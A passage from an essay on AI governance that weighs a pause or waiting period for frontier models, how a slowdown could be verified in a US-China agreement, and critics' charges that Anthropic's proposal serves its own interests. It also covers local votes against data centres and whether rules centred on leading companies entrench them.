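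This objection matters more for longer delays. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. If China's lag is similar, America can delay for a few weeks and keep its lead, but a two-year delay would need China's cooperation. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants a pause now and an attempt to negotiate with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful building, export controls on chips and a modest slowdown can make the risk very small.

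Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheats. A waiting period is particularly easy to evade, because a company could let researchers use the new model for safety work and then apply what they learn to making models more capable. Evaluators with the same access as employees might notice this, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verifying any slowdown. Inspectors checking an agreement between countries would have less access and more reason for suspicion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Inspectors could probably find a huge training run more easily than a new algorithm, because the run needs many chips. The two governments have begun with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of inspections.

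In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei being the one to propose a slower race. Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares when he made the proposal, and a leader has an obvious interest in rules that hold others back. Karpf grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on news of the 14-day wait. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the wait to cost the company much.

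Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to let a government set the length of the wait, but not a reason to reject a wait altogether, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make everyone safer. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but recommends 60 to 90 for a law, which suggests that companies acting voluntarily are likely to wait less time than such a law would require.

### Whether public pressure has to wait

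People in some places have already voted against data centres, in local ballots in November 2026. Cunningham and colleagues reported that opposition had helped to stop some projects earlier that year.

So public pressure doesn't have to wait for a broad economic transformation, which the statistics didn't yet show. In September, world leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the call and asked for practical measures.

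People can see a data centre, and they commonly worry that it will raise energy prices. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider anxiety about AI and the economy. He may be partly right, though people can also just dislike paying more for electricity. Either way, a vote on where to build a data centre does not affect whether a model may approve changes to its own training code.

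The opposition to data centres still weakens one argument for waiting, which is that voters won't care about AI until it changes the economy. But people who want rules for internal deployment have yet to connect a decision inside a company to something voters already care about. Blocking a data centre is only an indirect substitute for those rules, because it may slow research by limiting the supply of chips, but the company still decides how to use the chips it has.

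### Whether a focus on companies entrenches them

Concentrating intervention on a few companies could make them more powerful. Their staff would help write the rules, smaller rivals might struggle to afford compliance, and officials who depend on the companies for information might become reluctant to challenge them. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei responds to the charge of regulatory capture (an industry turning regulation to its own advantage) by saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

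Whether a rule helps rivals catch up with the leading company depends on its design. A waiting period that covers only models well ahead of existing ones mainly restricts the leader, which gives rivals a chance to catch up. If every company had to cut its research computing by the same percentage, the leader would probably stay in front. A fixed ceiling on research computing would restrict the largest companies first, without affecting small ones.

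Governments can also keep other checks in place. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with both points. To limit favouritism, Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model only over four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

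Leaving the companies alone would entrench them too. If a company automated its research in secret and gained a large lead, its rivals would struggle to catch up, and the public would have had no say in how it gained that lead. Outside evaluators reduce that danger only if they can report to someone other than the company, a condition worth writing into the law that gives them access.
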